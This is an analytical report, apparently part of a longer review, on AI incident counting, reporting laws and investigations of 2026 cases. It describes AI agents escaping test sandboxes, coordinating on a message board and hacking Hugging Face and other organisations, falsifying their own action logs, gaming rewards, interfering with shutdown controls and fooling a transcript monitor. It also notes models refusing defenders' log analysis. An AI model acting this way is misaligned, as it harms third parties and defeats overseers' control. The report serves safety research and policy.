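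A project at MIT uses a language model to classify the database's incidents, and it classifies only 2% as happening before a system's release. Journalists rarely see what happens inside a developer's test environment, so the figure probably reflects what outsiders can observe more than when failures occur. The agent break-ins that developers disclosed in July 2026 all happened during tests.

The OECD runs an incident monitor that draws on news coverage and uses AI to write its summaries. Its entry *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026) records that agents escaped their containment and breached other companies, but also that no agents left OpenAI's network. Both statements can be true if the models kept running on OpenAI's computers while accessing those of other companies, but the entry gives little information about which barrier held.

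Incident totals range from 30 to more than 25,000, depending on what each collection counts. Globaia gives the OECD figure, and ITWeb reports the total for the Vienna Agentic Incidents Database. Heute's *Wenn KI versagt* describes a new register that merges seven older ones, and Mynavi News' *AIエージェントのセキュリティ事案354件、実被害は127件* (2026) covers an archive of agent security cases. Cyera, a security vendor, made its own count for *Agent-Inflicted Damage*.

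| Collection | What it counts | Total |
|---|---|---|
| ai-incidents.eu | Records from seven collections, some of them about the same event | 25,824 |
| OECD monitor | Incidents and hazards in the news | More than 14,000 |
| Orca AI Incident Archive | Accidents, research, policy documents, software flaws and threat reports about AI agents | 354 |
| AI Incident Database | Incidents, mostly from press articles | 346 in 2025 |
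| Cyera | Damage by AI agents with no attacker involved | 188 |
| Vienna Agentic Incidents Database | Incidents involving autonomous agents | 30 since 2022 |

Only 127 of the Orca archive's 354 records involve confirmed harm. Another 70 are policy documents, so a new law about AI agents could raise the archive's total.

### Thirty incidents and 53 cases

The 30 incidents in the Vienna database include deleted files and databases, cyber intrusions, and agents that interfered with shutdown controls. In September 2026, OpenAI alone disclosed 53 cases of a single kind, in which its agents had posted ChatGPT users' uploaded images on image-hosting sites. Outsiders could hardly have found these cases because the links were not publicly listed, but OpenAI could search its own logs.

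The two numbers are also in different units. PetaPixel's *OpenAI Says Agents Leaked 53 Private Images From ChatGPT Users* (2026) quotes OpenAI as finding "53 instances to date". Most outlets took this to mean 53 images, but The Brussels Times' *OpenAI admits to posting ChatGPT users' photos online* (2026) notes that it could also mean 53 users with several images each. An incident database editor might enter the whole episode as one incident.

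A database could record one earlier case as a single incident or as thousands, depending on the unit it counts. Between May and July 2026, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems used a German wiki as a message board. Four outside researchers counted 14,666 edits to 4,584 pages by 3,103 agents, according to Infobae's *Unión Europea examina un incidente grave de seguridad* (2026).

OpenAI's disclosure about the leaked images gives some evidence of how its layers worked. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI's rogue agents leaked 53 user images and hit US agency sites* that OpenAI removes account details from users' data before training and uses a filter to strip out names and contact details. The agents could still send the images out, so the limits on their internet access had failed. Because OpenAI had cut the link between images and accounts, it also could not warn the people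 affected. This is a small example of misaligned layers, since one privacy safeguard prevented another. OpenAI would not say when the agents posted the images, so outsiders cannot work out how long detection took.

### What companies disclose

OpenAI set up a standing procedure for reporting such cases in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published on 16 September 2026 with six reports. Any employee can flag a case, and the safety and alignment teams decide whether to publish it. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*, the company aims to publish simple cases within six business days and cases needing a minor investigation within 12. Larger investigations have no deadline, so the most serious cases may take the longest to be published.

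ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* notes that each report describes what happened, any harm and how OpenAI discovered the behaviour, which is far more detail than a press article usually offers. In one case, OpenAI found 27 instances of an unreleased model altering the summaries it used to continue its work. Without knowing how many summaries OpenAI examined, readers cannot tell whether 27 reflects a high rate or a very low one. OpenAI also warns that the reports do not indicate how often such behaviour occurs.

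*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list kept by the independent evaluator METR, includes 21 incidents from Anthropic's documents about its new models, three from an OpenAI blog post and two that companies shared anonymously. The counts depend partly on how much each company publishes, so they don't show that Anthropic's agents misbehave seven times as often as OpenAI's. METR leaves out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, and cannot rule out much worse incidents that companies kept quiet about or never caught.

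After the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic reviewed more than 140,000 of its evaluation runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had entered other organisations' systems, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*. That is about one per 47,000 runs. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* reports that AISI found unauthorised real-world actions in 10 of 122 runs in July, or 8%. AISI's rate is nearly 4,000 times Anthropic's, but AISI's tests deliberately allowed internet access, switched off some of the developers' safeguards and counted a wider range of actions. Anthropic's three incidents followed a configuration error that left a connection open. To judge how Claude models behave when they have the opportunity, readers would need to know how many runs that error affected.

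### Under-reporting

Companies have often disclosed incidents late, or only after someone else did. Fischer and Presta report in *AI Goes Off Script* (2026) that OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that an agent had breached a Medicare statistics portal, and then emailed a general public inbox. Google took nearly two months to disclose that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so when a newspaper asked.

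OpenAI officials knew about the German wiki too, but chose not to disclose it. The company later explained that the activity was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*. But repeats matter when judging a layer, because they are evidence that it is still letting the same behaviour through.

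Outside researchers then identified at least 12 more websites that OpenAI's agents had reached (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*). If OpenAI published the full list of sites it had found on its own, researchers could use the overlap between the two lists to estimate how many sites neither had found. This capture-recapture estimate would probably be too low.

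### What the law requires

Reporting duties now apply in the European Union and California. New York's RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law, SB 315, take effect at the start of 2027.

| | European Union (AI Act) | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment | Death or injury from stolen model weights or loss of control of a model, harm from a catastrophic risk, or some kinds of deception by a model | Essentially the same as California |
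| Deadline | Without undue delay | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
| Recipient | The European Commission's AI Office | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or another suitable authority in the 24-hour cases | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Publication | None required as a matter of routine | An anonymised yearly summary, starting in 2027 | Yearly reports by the new office |

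The EU duty to report "without undue delay" covers developers of the most powerful general-purpose models. A voluntary Code of Practice sets the deadlines at two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the code, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

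The AI Office also accepts reports from other people. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes an anonymous channel for employees and contractors, and another for companies that build products on someone else's model. The general complaints tool is not anonymous and excludes breaches of the rules for general-purpose models. A member of the public who finds traces of a rogue agent therefore has no obvious place to report them, although outsiders found several of this year's cases.

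The public has so far learned very little from reports under these laws. A Commission spokesman confirmed that OpenAI had sent a report after the wiki episode became public, but did not say when it arrived. According to Fischer and Presta, no agent breakout in the United States has clearly met the legal definition. A count of zero in California's first yearly summary would therefore reflect that definition more than how well the safeguards worked.

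### The Hugging Face break-in as a test of the laws

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal evaluation in July 2026, exposing failures in several layers of safeguards at once. According to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, California officials said that the incident fell below the threshold for mandatory reporting under the state's law on critical safety incidents. Nobody was hurt, so probably only the law's clause on deception could have applied, which covers only deception that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

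An official told Reuters that OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed the European Commission of their incidents before these became public (*EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, 2026). It is still unclear whether the AI Act required them to. Fischer and Presta point out that the break-in arguably caused none of the harms the Act lists. The Commission's guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but it isn't binding.

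Lawyers also disagree about whether the Act covers models that are still being tested. A Commission official told reporters that the rules do not apply during the test phase, but start to apply if a model leaves its test environment and affects the EU market. Developers may challenge this reading. If they succeed, the EU could not require reports on the kind of incident that developers disclosed most prominently in 2026.

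The AI Office judged that the two companies had not volunteered enough information, and asked for more on their security, outside evaluations and monitoring of use. It has had strong powers to seek such information since 2 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that it can require documents from developers of general-purpose models, seek fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, and evaluate a model itself if the answers are insufficient. These powers could produce information that incident reports lack, such as the number of runs in which a safeguard was active, but the AI Office has to know that something happened before it can ask the right questions.

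### Why a rising count is hard to read

The number of incidents in a database depends on four quantities:

records = uses × incidents per use × share noticed × share recorded

Suppose AI agents carry out 10 million tasks in one year and cause harm once in every 100,000 tasks, for a total of 100 incidents. People notice 20% of the incidents, and half of those reach a database, so it gains 10 records. The next year the agents carry out 40 million tasks but cause harm only once in every 200,000, for a total of 200 incidents. After a year of headlines, people notice 40% of the incidents, and three quarters of those reach the database, so it gains 60 records. The number of new records has risen sixfold, although the number of incidents has only doubled and the rate of harm per task has halved.

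The real counts have the same ambiguity. The Orca archive holds 121 records for 2025 and 232 for the first nine months of 2026, about two and a half times the monthly rate. The highest monthly count is 51, in September 2026. By then, journalists were looking for rogue agents and companies were searching their logs. OpenAI had found about two dozen incidents by mid-September, and the number kept rising as staff examined older records, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI agents leaked 53 ChatGPT-user images onto the internet*. Those discoveries raise the 2026 count without showing that agents behaved worse in September than in May. The archive's editors may also add cases to past months, so comparisons with recent months can change.

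Separating the four quantities requires information from outside the database. Developers can supply the number of uses. Researchers can estimate the share of incidents that are noticed by searching a random sample of old logs with one fixed method and checking how many of the incidents they find were already known. Counts of severe harm are somewhat safer to compare over time than counts of minor harm, because people are less likely to overlook a death or a hospital shutdown. But counts of severe harm are small, so chance affects them more.

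### What near misses reveal

Near misses reveal more about layers than accidents do, partly because there are more of them. Suppose the last layer around an AI system stops 99% of the dangerous actions that reach it, and 100 reach it in a year. On average, there will be one accident and 99 near misses. If an earlier layer weakens and twice as many actions reach the last one, the averages double to two accidents and 198 near misses. A rise from one accident to two could easily be bad luck, but chance alone would almost never double the near misses from 99 to 198.

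A near miss also shows which layer worked. In one of AISI's July tests, an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and used false identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer, who worked for neither AISI nor the model's developer, refused. No safety plan should count on an outsider to stop an attack. A database built from press reports could easily miss this event because it caused no harm.

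Near misses are still a biased sample, because they are the actions that the last layer is good at stopping. The actions that get past every layer may be quite different. A company with attentive staff will also record more near misses than a careless one, so regulators who rank companies by their totals would punish the attentive company.

The laws mostly require a report only after harm has occurred, which excludes nearly all of these events. After the wiki episode, OpenAI said in a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* that there was no clear standard for reporting misbehaviour that does not look like a security incident but could reveal future risks. In October 2026, three US agencies published voluntary practices that call some of these events "control incidents". Eurasia Review summarises a control incident as a significant action by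 a highly capable agent that breaches the limits on its task or on human oversight, without direction from an operator or attacker. The definition does not require harm, but companies are not obliged to report such incidents.

### The information a report needs

Most incident records describe the harm and say little about the defences. The Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry*, run by a security vendor, is a partial exception because its editors record whether a safeguard existed and whether it held. Finding out which layer failed takes more than that. An invented report from the coding agent could look like this:

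| Field | Entry | What it helps a reader find out |
|---|---|---|
| Event | The agent tried to delete 40 shared files through a Python script | What the layers faced |
| Layers present | Refusal training, test environment, automatic check, log monitor, with the version of each | Which layers should have stopped it |
| Layers that failed | The model did not refuse; the environment gave access to the files; the check allowed the script | Where to start repairs, and which layers failed together |
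| What stopped it | An alert from the log monitor, after 12 files were gone | Which layer the company now relies on |
| Time to detection | 55 minutes, 10 until the alert and 45 until a responder read it | Whether the monitor or the staff caused the delay |
| Recent changes | New model installed two days earlier | Whether an assumption had become out of date |
| Amount of use | One million commands that day, and two similar events that month | How often this happens |

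The entry for each failed layer should also record whether the layer made a mistake or never received the case. If many companies used the same form, investigators could count how often the same two layers failed together, which they cannot do from press reports. Dixon and Frase (2025), in *AI Incidents*, argue similarly for standard fields in mandatory reports, which voluntary and citizen reports could then also use.

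Public records will never contain some of the most useful evidence. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, point out that public data leave out an agent's written reasoning and browsing history. Without these, an investigator may be unable to tell whether the agent misunderstood its task or followed an instruction hidden in a web page. A misunderstanding would call for better training, while a hidden instruction would call for better screening of what the agent reads.

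The form also needs room for more than one AI system. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) criticises draft EU guidance on a separate reporting duty for high-risk AI systems because the guidance assumes that a single system causes each incident. The paper cites pricing algorithms in Germany's fuel market that reacted to each other and pushed prices up without explicit coordination. Each owner could truthfully have reported that its own algorithm worked as designed.

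### GovAI's proposals and the objections

GovAI's brief, written by Zaheed Kara and published in September 2026, makes seven recommendations to lawmakers:

- extend mandatory reporting to near misses;
- cover incidents during training, evaluation and a company's internal use;
- require independent investigations of the more serious incidents and near misses;
- make it easier to establish whose agent did something;
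- specify which data developers must keep;
- try out safe harbours, which give some legal protection to companies that report early and candidly;
- make developers plan repairs, check that they carry them out, and share the lessons with the rest of the industry.

The first two would have brought the Hugging Face break-in clearly within the law. The fourth matters because the owner of a small website usually can't tell which company's agent has visited. The researchers who studied the German wiki had an unusually easy case because the agents identified themselves. The fifth would help investigators trace an incident through each layer, but it conflicts with the promise to delete customers' data quickly. Privacy is less of an obstacle in the companies' own test environments, where most of this year's break-ins began.

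Reporting every near miss would be a heavy burden. If the coding agent's log monitor catches three dangerous commands a day that the automatic check allowed, one company would file more than 1,000 reports a year about one agent, and officials would soon start skimming them. A better rule would require individual reports only when a single layer, or luck, prevented serious harm, and monthly totals for the rest. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, which draws on nine cases from safety-critical industries, similarly considers how mandatory thresholds and voluntary channels can work together. The company should already be recording most of the required information for its own use, so the extra work is mainly checking and sending it.

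Legal exposure is a harder problem, because a candid account of which layers failed could also help a prosecutor or a victim's lawyer. California's attorney general has already subpoenaed OpenAI over its incidents. Companies that expect their reports to be used against them may investigate less thoroughly or let lawyers write the report. GovAI's safe harbour is meant to change that incentive, and aviation's confidential reporting schemes work in a similar way. But a negligent company could use such protection to escape the consequences of its negligence. Lawmakers could reduce this risk by protecting only the report itself, so that victims could still sue on evidence from other sources, and by withdrawing the protection from companies that conceal incidents or delay reporting them. Nobody has tried this with AI developers, so it makes sense to begin with a pilot, as GovAI suggests.

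Developers can also argue that a detailed report would show attackers which layers are weak. That is a strong argument against immediate publication, especially before a repair, but a weaker one against telling a regulator in confidence. The regulator could publish the lessons later without the technical details. It would need good security, because a store of unrepaired weaknesses would attract thieves. Keeping everything secret is also risky, because models from different developers can share vulnerabilities, and a developer that never hears of another's near miss may not fix the same weakness in its own model.

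## Investigations of individual failures

Incident records can show that a layer failed, but they rarely explain why. Investigators reconstruct a single event in order and establish what each layer should have done, what it did, and why the two differed. For example, a database might record that an agent got past a network block. Investigators might find that the block worked as intended and that the agent used a second route another team had left open. In that case, strengthening the block would not fix the problem.

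The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is a good case to study because Hugging Face, a group of outside researchers and the company whose agents carried out the attack have all published accounts of it.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that test whether an AI agent can break into software through a specified flaw. Each agent worked in a sandbox without direct internet access. OpenAI provided an internal repository from which agents could install software packages, partly so that they would not need that access. About 95% of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

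OpenAI's technical report traces the trouble back to the spring, when agents in training began leaving notes for each other in the repository.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent left a note asking other agents for a missing file | OpenAI reports no one noticing |
| 26 May | Agents reached the internet through the repository | Around this time, an internal team saw the notes and some forbidden internet access |
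| 26–27 June | Agents in an ExploitGym run took control of the repository, and a security tool raised an alert | Responders traced the activity to the test, but on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| 4–7 July | The repository crashed, staff rebuilt it, and the tests resumed | Responders knew about the takeover, but the leaders in charge of incident response did not know how much the agents' communication mattered |
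| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again and set up a new message board | OpenAI reports no one noticing |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected the intrusion and cut off access |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced the intrusion, and OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected | Neither company knew whose agents were responsible |
| 19–20 July | An alert led OpenAI to stop the tests, and staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | Both companies |

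OpenAI had a warning two weeks before the break-in, and recognised nine days after the break-in began that its own agents had taken part. The 19 July alert was about an attack on OpenAI's own research systems, which the agents had also entered. Staff began stopping the tests five and a half hours later, and in the meantime the agents gained control of more of those systems.

Hugging Face noticed much sooner. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits a detection system that uses a language model to separate security signals from daily noise. The agents had spread through several groups of servers over a weekend. The company later changed its alerting so that a serious signal would reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week. This suggests the first response was slower than it should have been, though the disclosure gives no times.

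According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the agents took about 17,600 actions in four and a half days. Hugging Face tried to analyse these actions with AI models, but the first ones it used refused much of the work because the logs were full of real attack commands. Fortune (2026) identified these models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Hugging Face switched to an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, which it could run on its own computers. Anthropic's safeguards worked as intended but slowed another company's defence. Neither company would have found this misalignment between layers by testing only its own.

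### Which layers were absent, failed or held

| Layer | What it should have done | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Filters for dangerous cyber activity | Block attacks | Absent, because OpenAI had switched them off to measure the models' full ability |
| Model training | Keep agents within their task | Failed in most agents that found the message board |
| Separation between agents | Stop agents from communicating | Failed, because the agents shared one repository |
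| Block on internet traffic | Keep agents off the internet | Stopped a direct attempt, but not traffic through the repository |
| Security monitoring | Alert staff to intrusions | Raised alerts on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July, but OpenAI mentions none during the break-in |
| Monitoring of written reasoning | Detect agents planning to break rules | Absent from these tests, because OpenAI had concentrated it on internal coding |
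| Staff response | Stop dangerous runs | Failed on 27 June, and succeeded on 19 July after the damage |
| Hugging Face's defences | Keep intruders out, or detect them | Let the agents in, then detected them and shut them out |

The repository was a common cause of failure for two apparently separate layers, the block on internet traffic and the separation between agents, because both depended on it being secure. The repository was also meant to be a safety measure. After the crash in early July, staff repaired the weaknesses they had found and restarted the tests on 7 July. Agents got back on the internet just after midnight through a different weakness.

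An earlier containment failure, in May, may also have weakened the models' training and helped make the agents more inclined to break out in July. The research model was in training during the weeks when the first message board and the accidental internet access existed. In some training tasks it earned rewards for getting around limits, and OpenAI found that this behaviour increased over one training run.

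The failure on 27 June was different because the security tool raised an alert and responders correctly identified the source, but the run continued. A more sensitive detector would not have helped. OpenAI does not explain in its report why the run continued, though it accepts that early signals could have triggered an earlier response. It now expects staff to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, which directly addresses this failure.

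OpenAI argues that the safeguards on its commercial products would have made a large difference. In preliminary experiments, adding the instructions and software that surround its coding product cut attempts to compromise infrastructure to less than 1% of their previous rate. A second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones. OpenAI also reports that its current monitor of written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. These results are encouraging, but OpenAI obtained them after it knew what the agents had done, and the alert would have helped only if the security team had acted on it.

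### What METR could examine

OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to study the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the main message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Of 533 agents already active on the board when the attack began, more than 90% quickly took part. Many wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but joined because it might help the group.

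OpenAI describes the agents as attacking Hugging Face to steal solutions to their tasks, but Wijk and colleagues conclude that they mainly wanted to learn how the scoring program worked. Many agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, and they had already found a way to produce the correct final answers. They held back from using it because they expected the scoring program to check how they had obtained those answers, but OpenAI had never set up such a check. If Wijk and colleagues are right, the agents attacked partly to get around a safeguard that did not exist, and hiding the solutions better would not have removed that motive.

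The researchers had unusually good access in some respects. They spent six days at OpenAI, spoke in some depth with nine of its staff, and received more than 70,000 messages and files from the board, along with about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' full written reasoning. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth roughly $400,000.

The investigation benefited from access to a broader set of transcripts. OpenAI at first supplied about 285, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. Such a sample cannot show what share of agents joined the attack, because it tends to leave out agents that did not join. After the researchers pointed out the sample's limitations, OpenAI supplied another 1,196 transcripts, chosen by whether an agent had used the message board. The researchers traced a random sample of 100 messages back to the agents that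 wrote them and estimated that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of relevant activity on the board. But most of the transcripts had gaps, so they recorded only a little over 90% of that activity.

Other limits remained:

- They could not question the research model, which OpenAI had locked away, or search OpenAI's systems themselves.
- Some agents had experimented with falsifying the record of their own actions. At least 96 transcripts contained false entries. The ones the researchers found were small and obvious, but better forgeries would be harder to find.
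- Reading the transcripts would have taken people far too long, so the researchers relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. In one case, such an agent made a plainly deceptive act sound much milder than it was.
- OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. The researchers state that, apart from the removals they mark, nothing important to their conclusions is missing.

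They also acknowledge that wanting companies to invite investigators in future affected some of their drafting decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. Any investigation that depends on an invitation is open to the same influence.

The agreed scope matters even more for anyone studying layers, because it excluded the effectiveness of safeguards, the extent of the security breach, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned repairs. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period under study as 7 to 13 July, but Wijk and colleagues explain that the agreed period began on 26 June and that nearly all their evidence came from 7 July or later. The decision on 27 June to let the run continue was therefore within the agreed dates but outside the agreed questions.

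METR's investigation is strong evidence of what the agents did, but much weaker evidence of why OpenAI's layers failed to stop them. Readers depend mainly on OpenAI for the reasons. The researchers did not check OpenAI's report or see it before publication. A court may examine the failure more closely, because California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the *Los Angeles Times* reported.

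### Anthropic's open test environments

According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began searching its own records on 23 July, after OpenAI's disclosure, and had found the three incidents by the next day. The earliest dated from April, so some of the evidence had been available for about three months before anyone looked for it.

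All three incidents took place in test environments run by Irregular, an outside company that evaluates models for several AI developers. Anthropic told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. Claude entered the systems of three real organisations while looking for its fictional targets. In what Anthropic then considered the most serious case, Claude took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. Anthropic managed to contact two of the organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

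The filters that block cyberattacks were off, as they were at OpenAI. Nobody had checked that the environment was closed, and Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of test transcripts afterward. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) concludes that Anthropic had largely relied on one layer, the configuration of the environment. An outside layer limited one incident, in which Claude published a malicious software package in a public registry. The registry's security systems removed the package after about an hour, but 15 real systems had already installed it.

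Anthropic's September report added a fourth incident, from January. It occurred in a group of tests with internet access that Anthropic's first search had missed. Staff discovered the gap while collecting transcripts for a separate METR investigation. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that this scan flagged, and found nothing else as serious. Anthropic also reported that Claude had deleted records in one of the original incidents, a detail the July account had left out.

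Anthropic also revised its explanation. In July it had called the incidents closer to operational failures than training failures, because Claude had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated. Researchers tested this explanation by restarting one model, Claude Mythos 5, from points in its transcript with clearer evidence that the targets were real. The model wrote more often that it might cause harm, but its actions barely changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents partly to biased reasoning and recklessness in the models. Closing the internet connection would have prevented all four incidents but would not have corrected these faults.

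Researchers then checked which of Anthropic's other layers would have caught the three original incidents. The filters on a released model, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked all three, and the classifier that vets commands in Claude Code would have blocked two. A new monitor that reads transcripts afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, which Anthropic considers the most worrying, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. The same faulty reasoning could therefore defeat both the model's training and the monitor, which is a good reason to be cautious about OpenAI's more favourable result with a broadly similar monitor.

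METR's agreement with Anthropic is broader than the one it had with OpenAI. It runs for eight weeks and can be extended, covers transcripts from outside the incident dates, and lets employees share confidential information.

### One evaluator, several companies

According to press accounts, three of the four escapes disclosed in summer 2026 involved Irregular. This is true if the four are OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face and the cases that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta disclosed between 30 July and 5 August. That count excludes Google's Gemini case and AISI's July tests, in which internet access was deliberate.

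OpenAI confirmed its own Irregular case in a statement on 4 August, explaining that a model had attacked a real website whose name matched that of a fictional target (OpenAI, 2026). The evidence about Meta is more limited. Citing people familiar with the matter, Mann reported in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 had changed another company's internal systems. In *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, Willison (2026) quotes a Meta spokesperson who blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular. A letter from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) gives the same explanation, but it relies on Meta's disclosure and press reports, so it is not independent confirmation.

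Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* states that the three disclosures all refer to the same underlying issue, which came from a single test scenario, so they are not three independent failures. Irregular's engineers had chosen a company name that they believed was fictional, and their initial check missed a little-known website with that name. Models from several developers then attacked the site. Each developer had its own models, staff and safeguards, but all relied on Irregular to keep the test closed, so a fault in one supplier could expose several companies at once.

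Anthropic's July report describes three scenarios, only one of which involved the shared name. In another, Claude scanned about 9,000 internet addresses before it found a way into a real company. The open internet connection is more likely than the shared name to be the common cause, because all the incidents depended on it.

Irregular's involvement in three of the four cases does not show that it is more careless than other evaluators. It works with many of the leading developers, so it may run a large share of these tests. A shared evaluator can also warn all its customers when one of them finds a fault. Anthropic told Irregular about its findings on 27 July, and Irregular notified OpenAI of a similar incident two days later. Without that warning, OpenAI might have taken much longer to find the incident.

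### Recurring faults

| Case | Belief about isolation | Gap in monitoring | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | OpenAI thought its controls kept agents off the internet | No monitor of written reasoning on these tests | Hugging Face detected the intrusion, and OpenAI later traced it to its own agents |
| Anthropic's models at Irregular | Anthropic and Irregular thought the connection was closed | Review of only a sample of transcripts, after the event | Anthropic searched old records after OpenAI's disclosure |
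| OpenAI's model at Irregular | Testers intended the environment to be closed | OpenAI's statement does not describe one | Irregular told OpenAI |
| AISI's July tests | No false belief, because access was deliberate | No monitor designed for the tests | AISI's general security monitoring noticed unusual traffic |

The clearest pattern is a false belief that the test environment was isolated. Testers at Irregular could have found the fault in minutes by trying to reach the internet from inside the environment. OpenAI's sandboxes blocked direct traffic, so they would probably have passed that check, and its testers would have had to look for indirect routes. Anthropic now asks outside evaluators to verify the configuration before every test and, under close supervision, to have the model itself try to get out. Even a fictional name needs to be checked more than once, because somebody may later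 register a matching website.

Monitoring gaps also recur, partly because cybersecurity tests are hard to monitor. Irregular says the logs are full of attacks that the models are supposed to make, so ordinary detection tools flag nearly everything. It reports that the incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. A useful monitor therefore has to check activity against the targets each test allows. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a case without such a monitor, in which the activity went undiscovered for three days. AISI's staff contained it within about an hour of discovering it.

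Outsiders discovered some of these failures, but not all. Hugging Face found the intrusion before OpenAI did, and OpenAI learned of its other incident from Irregular. But Anthropic and AISI found their own cases, and the victims that Anthropic reached had noticed nothing. Anthropic looked for its cases because another company's disclosure gave it a reason to.

Many of the tasks across these cases were also broken, a fault that has little to do with isolation. ExploitGym had 198 tasks, or 22% of the total, that no model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. In two of Anthropic's July incidents, Claude had failed to reach its intended target before it turned to a real one. AISI found that mistakes in some of its instructions had made the task look impossible. These mistakes do not fully explain what happened, because some of AISI's agents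 misbehaved even when they had everything they needed.

A controlled experiment supports a related explanation. Anthropic deliberately trained a model in 80 flawed environments where it could earn rewards by cheating. In simulations, the resulting model was willing to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems, while the same model before this training misbehaved less. The experiment tested flawed training rather than impossible tests, but because it compared the model before and after that training, it is better evidence about causes than another case would be.

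More disclosures followed the summer's in November 2026, when Trajectory Labs and Epoch AI each published an account of agents probing Epoch's live website. Having two accounts is useful because comparing them can reveal gaps in either one.

### Hindsight, selection and missing base rates

Warning signs are easy to see once you know how a case ended. The alert on 27 June now looks like an obvious reason to stop, but OpenAI has not published how many similar alerts its staff had rightly dismissed. Suppose they saw 50 alerts a month about agents behaving oddly in security tests, and one came before a serious incident. Stopping the run every time might still be the right policy, but it would interrupt 49 harmless runs. To judge the decision fairly, investigators would have to show a mix of old alerts to people who do not know what followed and see which ones they would have acted on.

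Selection is a problem because the public sees only failures that someone detected and chose to disclose. The disclosures clustered in July and August partly because one disclosure prompted the next search, but the earliest Anthropic incident dates from January. METR has urged companies to log all such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious in depth, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A fixed rule for choosing cases would reduce the problem, especially if someone outside the company applied it, but it would still leave out failures that nobody noticed.

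A single case can prove that a safeguard is fallible without showing how often it fails. Even Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts does not give a useful failure rate, because most of the transcripts came from work in which a model had no reason to attack anything, and Anthropic has not published the number of tests in which models accidentally had internet access.

Researchers can partly estimate a failure rate by rerunning a recorded case many times. One of Anthropic's models stopped its attack once it realised that its target was real, and in July the company cited this as a reason for cautious optimism. When researchers restarted the model from earlier points in the transcript, it usually kept attacking, so the original outcome may have been luck. In a simulated version of another incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30%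 for two newer models. These rates are for one reconstructed situation, and the newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that they were in a simulation.

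## Audits, safety cases and company disclosures

Companies make claims about their safeguards in safety policies, risk reports and answers to questionnaires, even when no known failure has prompted an investigation. Outsiders can check these claims more easily if the company has written down what each one depends on.

### Safety cases with live indicators

For anyone studying layered safeguards, the most useful part of a safety case is the list of assumptions behind its argument. The people who maintain the coding agent's automatic check may believe that the log monitor catches what the check misses. If they never write this down, nobody has a reason to tell them when it stops being true. In a safety case, this belief becomes a claim that needs its own evidence.

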